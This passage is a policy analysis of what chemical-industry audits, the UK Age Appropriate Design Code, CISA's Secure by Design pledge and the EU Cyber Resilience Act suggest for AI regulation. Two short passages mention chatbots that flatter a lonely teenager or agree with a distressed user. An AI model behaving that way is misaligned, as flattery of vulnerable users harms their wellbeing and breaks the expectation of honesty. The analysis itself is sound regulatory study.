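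One likely reason for the disappointing result is that Responsible Care's auditors check whether a company has a system for managing pollution, not whether its pollution is below a set level. An audit of an AI company's safety framework could have the same flaw. The auditor might confirm that the company runs its tests and holds its meetings, even though the model it releases is as dangerous as before.

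Government rules had also expanded to cover 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues. By 2005 non-members had to do much of the same work, so certification could add less. These studies therefore measure the benefit of auditing on top of a fairly extensive legal minimum, which AI companies in the US do not yet have.

Certification every three years also suits a chemical plant better than an AI model, which its developer may replace within months. A regulator can largely stop a plant's emissions by closing it, but cannot shut down an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied.

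### The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code is a statutory code for online services that children are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office issued it, and it took full effect in September 2021. Under the Code, a company must set children's privacy settings to "high" by default unless it can show a compelling reason not to.

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024 to protect children's safety and privacy. Of these, 42 came in 2021, more than in any other year. The jump was larger for protections that apply by default, which the Code most clearly demands. The four companies announced 12 of these from 2017 to 2020, 25 in 2021 and 26 afterwards. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began giving new users under 16 private accounts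 by default. That year Meta also stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests.

This is good circumstantial evidence, and Wood thinks it reasonable to conclude that regulation was driving such changes. But the announcements mentioned a specific law only five times, and never the Code. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act were also coming, and companies often act before a law is final, sometimes to argue that they can regulate themselves. Snap's busiest year was 2023, which fits those two laws better than the Code. Wood is also a former deputy commissioner at the office that issued the Code, so he is not a detached observer, though he is open about the limits of his evidence.

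A better test would compare Britain with countries that had no such code. Wood wants companies to state where each change applies, which would make this easier. Even then, a company that redesigns its app for Britain may find it cheaper to change it everywhere, and the comparison would show no difference even though the Code caused the change. Wood also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why, but only eight replied, with limited information. *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024) counted 91 changes across six platforms and described the Code as having "catalyzed" them, but it also relied on company announcements, so it adds little evidence about the cause.

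A count of changes also doesn't measure whether children are safer. Wood's follow-up study recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026 but found that significant risks persisted, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026). At the four largest companies, the most common changes were now optional tools such as parental controls. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the earlier trend. In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) also considers the more charitable explanation that these companies had already built most of their defaults.

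The Online Safety Act treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having met its legal duty. Posos Devrani's main complaint is that this makes the codes "ceilings rather than floors". A legal minimum for AI could have the same effect if following an official checklist protected a company that knew its product was still dangerous.

As with these platforms, a few companies serve most chatbot users and can quickly change a setting for everyone, and an outsider can open a test account to check whether they have. Californian officials could check the memory and notification settings under Adam's Law this way. But checking settings would not reveal whether a chatbot flatters a lonely teenager, and the defaults on a company's own service do not protect a child who uses an open-weight model elsewhere. Posos Devrani notes that the Code has not kept pace with AI.

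### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 CISA, the US cyber security agency, followed its secure-by-design guidance with a pledge that 68 companies signed at the outset, according to GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge*. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* now lists 267, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco and small specialist firms.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* asks companies to make a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals for their business software. The goals include increasing the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and reducing default passwords shared by every copy of a product. Other goals are to make security updates easier to install and to let outsiders report flaws without fear of being sued. These goals are more concrete than most AI companies' promises, but companies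 can choose which products to start with, and no goal has a numerical target.

Some companies reported substantial changes. In an interview with The Record, CISA's Jack Cable praised Microsoft for expanding multi-factor authentication and Fortinet for requiring customers to receive automatic security updates. But CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from only ten companies, fewer than 4% of those that signed. The list is incomplete, since it omits Google, whose progress Cable also praised. Still, Bugcrowd, a security company that had signed the pledge, complained after six months that many other signatories had not published any tangible progress.

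CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence". Cable said the agency planned to work with a civil-society organisation that could give an independent view. But CISA's pages still carry only the companies' own reports, with no comparison between companies that signed and those that didn't, so it is hard to tell whether Microsoft or Fortinet would have made the same changes without a pledge.

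### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes comparable duties binding for connected hardware and software. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that manufacturers must deal with security from planning to maintenance, and that some important products may need an outside assessment before sale. Fines can reach €15 million, according to Friedrich's *CRA reporting requirement from September 2026*.

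| | Secure by Design pledge | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that choose to sign | Manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU |
| Main duty | Good-faith effort towards seven goals | Security in planning, design, development and maintenance |
| Security flaws | Publish a policy for receiving reports from outsiders | Fix flaws during the product's life and report those that attackers are exploiting |
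| Who checks | Nobody | National authorities, and outside assessors for some products |
| Penalty | None | Fines that can reach €15 million |

The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on the market (Freshfields, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026*, 2026). In *Get Ready*, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) expect that having to tell regulators about a flaw may also push companies to fix it and tell their customers. The main duties don't apply until 11 December 2027, so it is too early to say whether the Act prevents more attacks than the pledge did.

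Security faults are often easier to define than harms from AI. A product either has a shared default password or it doesn't, and a manufacturer can usually write a patch for a coding error. A developer can't patch a chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user in the same way, because the fault is not in one line of code. But counting problems is difficult in both fields. CISA warns that the number of reported flaws may rise for a time as a company becomes more thorough, and counts of detected CSAM can rise for the same reason.

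Ordinary software is also easy to copy, and many customers keep running old versions, but its manufacturer can build in automatic updates before selling it. The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies that other people hold. Duties like those in the Act would therefore work better for hosted AI services, or as checks that a developer must complete before publishing a model's weights.

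The Act applies to so many manufacturers that authorities can't inspect them all closely and will have to rely heavily on the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets the rules. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee far fewer companies and could examine each one in detail if it had enough expert staff to keep up with new models.
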